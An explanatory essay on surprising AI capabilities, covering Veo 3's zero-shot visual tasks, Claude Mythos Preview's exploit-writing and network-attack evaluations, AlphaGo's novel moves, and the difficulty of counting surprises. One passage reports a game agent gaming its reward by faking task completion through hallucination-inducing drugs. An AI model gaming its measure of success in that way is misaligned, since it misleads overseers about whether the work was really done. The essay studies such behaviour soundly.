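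Veo 3, which Google released in July 2025, produces eight-second videos from a written instruction and an optional starting picture. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined whether it could also do jobs for which engineers normally build separate programs. They gave it a picture and an instruction, such as moving a red circle along the white paths of a maze to a green circle. They tried 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and judged the videos themselves.

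| Task | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Sharpening a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Drawing the outlines of everything in a picture | 11 |
| Completing a simple 4 × 4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Driving a robot to a marked area | 7 |
| Covering each object in its own colour (segmentation) | 4 |
| Leading a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Adding natural colour to a picture | 1 |
| Popping numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

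Twelve attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. One success in 12 is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 38%. The results also depend on what counts as success. In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person retrieved it with a tool in 11 of the 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in every video except one.

For seven of the tasks, the team ran larger tests with stricter scoring. For the maze task, they used 50 mazes of each size and wrote a program to reject any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, its predecessor from a few months earlier. If all the mazes were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of about 14% per attempt for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2. If difficulty varied, the average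 rates would be higher.

A weak system can score well if it is allowed ten attempts. In another test, Veo 3 had to arrange between one and nine animals in a row without losing or adding any. It got the number right within ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures, but a system that picked a number from one to nine at random each time would do so for 69%.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3 on segmentation, which here meant colouring in each object in a picture. They used 50 easy pictures with one to three large objects and scored how well the coloured areas matched the true ones, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Veo 3 scored 0.74 on its best frame in ten attempts, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana, while a program built for segmentation did better. Veo 3's score fell to 0.66 when it was asked for a white background instead of a green one. The researchers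 think this may be because green screens are common in video, which would suggest that the ability depends on particular material in the training data.

Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each instruction before passing it to the video generator, and the researchers think this step probably solved the Sudoku. They found that another Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably solve the mazes or the robot task from the picture alone. The video generator therefore probably contributed to those results, but this test doesn't rule out help from the rewriter.

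Later tests were less favourable. In *MMGR*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on 240 mazes at three levels of difficulty and 300 Sudokus, some of them full-sized. It solved 3.67% of the mazes and none of the Sudokus. Gemini 3 Pro, which could answer in text, solved 59% of the mazes. The mazes, instructions and scoring differed from those in the DeepMind study, so the results aren't directly comparable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) offers a partial explanation, reporting that Veo 3 could follow short paths but failed on tasks that required longer planning.

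Google built Veo 3 to make convincing videos, so most of these abilities were not training goals. The exception is removing noise from a picture, which is close to how such generators are trained. It is unclear whether the training data contained examples of these tasks, because online videos include animated mazes and demonstrations of image-processing software, and nobody outside Google can search the data. Wiedemer and colleagues looked for these abilities after seeing what had happened with language models, so the abilities were not entirely unforeseen.

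### Claude Mythos Preview

The most consequential case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It can find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owners would not allow. It proved so good at this that Anthropic first released it only to selected partners, to give them time to fix their systems.

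*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the web browser Firefox, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, a difference far too large to be luck. Since the flaws were already known, this test measured only the ability to exploit them, not to find them.

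In a second comparison, the models searched about a thousand open-source projects for ways to crash them, and the team rated the severity of each crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten programs. At the two lowest levels, it produced only a few times as many crashes as Opus 4.6.

Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the model's skill at exploiting software flaws to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently, which also made it better at repairing flaws. This is plausible because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require working out how the program goes wrong, and a model that can keep testing and correcting its own work will do better at both. Ritchie's team found that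 training on office tasks improved software repair, which suggests that such habits can transfer between fields.

But because of the word "explicitly", the statement could still be true if the programming tasks included security exercises or if training rewarded the model for finding bugs. Outsiders can't inspect the training, and Anthropic has not published a comparison with a copy of the model trained without particular kinds of programming task, so the claim that the ability was untrained rests on the company's word.

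The model almost certainly learned about computer security from its training text, since textbooks, lectures and public reports on past flaws are widely available. But it could not have copied the answers to every test. Carlini and colleagues had it search for flaws that nobody had reported, because a model might have memorized known ones. The flaws it found included one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

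Few outsiders could check these discoveries at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic withheld the details. The company published digital fingerprints of some unreleased reports so that others can later confirm it did not change them. It also hired professional reviewers, who checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

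People had foreseen that AI models could develop hacking skills, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had been testing for them since 2023. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where scores were already rising quickly. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely do the Institute's beginner tasks, and no model could do any of its expert tasks until April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks.

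The Institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The same two models can seem to differ by a sudden leap or a moderate improvement, depending on how they are scored. The success rate for complete attacks went from zero to 30%, while performance measured in steps rose by about two fifths. Long tasks tend to produce this effect, as the ten-digit sums did, because every step has to succeed. An exploit also counts only if it works completely, so the rise from 2 to 181 may partly come from a steadier underlying improvement, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about earlier jumps.

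That would make the rise easier to explain, but not necessarily easier to predict. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The word "currently" suggests that the company did not think this was permanent. But the earlier models' exploit scores were near zero, which gave little basis for forecasting when the rise would come or how large it would be. On the available evidence, the ability was untrained but only partly unforeseen, because security researchers knew what to test for but were surprised by the timing and size of the improvement.

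The tests also do not show how well the model would do against a defended target, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment. The AI Security Institute concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The model's performance was still improving at the largest amount of computation the institute allowed, so the results may understate what it can do.

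### New abilities and unexpected uses of old ones

Many stories of surprising AI behaviour don't involve a new ability. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of unexpected behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest came from interviews and publications. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model under pressure will deceive or threaten someone, and its stories are mainly about researchers who were trying to do something else.

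The best-known case involves AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. On move 37 of the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and it helped AlphaGo win the game. According to David Silver, who led the project, some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

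DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win at Go, so its strength was intended. Its designers could predict that it would play well but not which moves it would make, since anyone who could foresee its best moves could play as well as it did. AlphaGo had learned from human games before it practised against itself, yet DeepMind estimated that a human player would have chosen this move about once in 10,000 times.

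Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a clearer case of discovery because it learned only by playing against itself. Silver recalls that over 40 days of training it found the standard corner openings that people had refined over many centuries. It then abandoned some of them for openings of its own, which professional players now study. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the program could test ideas millions of times. Few practical tasks let a program check its results so easily and reliably.

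The same kind of search can also produce successes that nobody wanted. In another anecdote in the collection, an agent playing a video game sought out drugs that made its character hallucinate, which made it appear to have completed its task. If the reward depends on what the game displays rather than what has happened in it, a false display earns the same reward as a real success. An agent can do this using the game's ordinary actions, without any new skill. Its designers failed to foresee that those actions could satisfy their measure of success without achieving the goal.

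Dharna and colleagues treat both stories as results of the same process, which rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have thought of it. They count AlphaGo's moves as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new knowledge, against the view that trained models only fill in gaps between their training examples. The evidence is strong for Go and similar games, but it applies to language models only where they can also try many approaches and get reliable feedback.

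The difference between a new ability and an unexpected use of an existing one affects what designers need to test. Testing for a list of skills might have alerted them to Mythos Preview's abilities, but it would not have revealed the trick with the hallucinations, because every action involved was already on the list. The same applies to the hostile answers that followed training on insecure code, since the original model could already write such sentences but did not.

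### How often do systems surprise their makers?

A collection of cases can show that surprises happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the projects in which nothing unexpected occurred. Twenty-six surprises would be a rate of about 5% if they came from 500 projects and 0.026% if they came from 100,000. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes for being striking, so the number of anecdotes doesn't indicate which rate is closer to the truth.

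People rarely report that an AI system lacks a capability nobody expected it to have. A company has little reason to announce that its translation program can't play chess, and a journalist has little reason to write about it. Wiedemer's team did better than most by publishing a list of tasks that Veo 3 failed, such as tying a knot, folding a shirt and completing a jigsaw. But they also chose which tasks to try, so Veo 3's success rate on them is weak evidence of how it would do across all possible tasks.

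Some abilities go unrecorded because nobody has tried them. GPT-2 could produce rough summaries as soon as its training ended, but its developers saw them only after they thought of adding "TL;DR:" to the end of an article. To estimate how often surprises occur, researchers would have to choose a broad set of tasks before testing a system, write down what they expect, and publish every result. Forecasting competitions come closest to this, though they usually cover only a few well-known tests.
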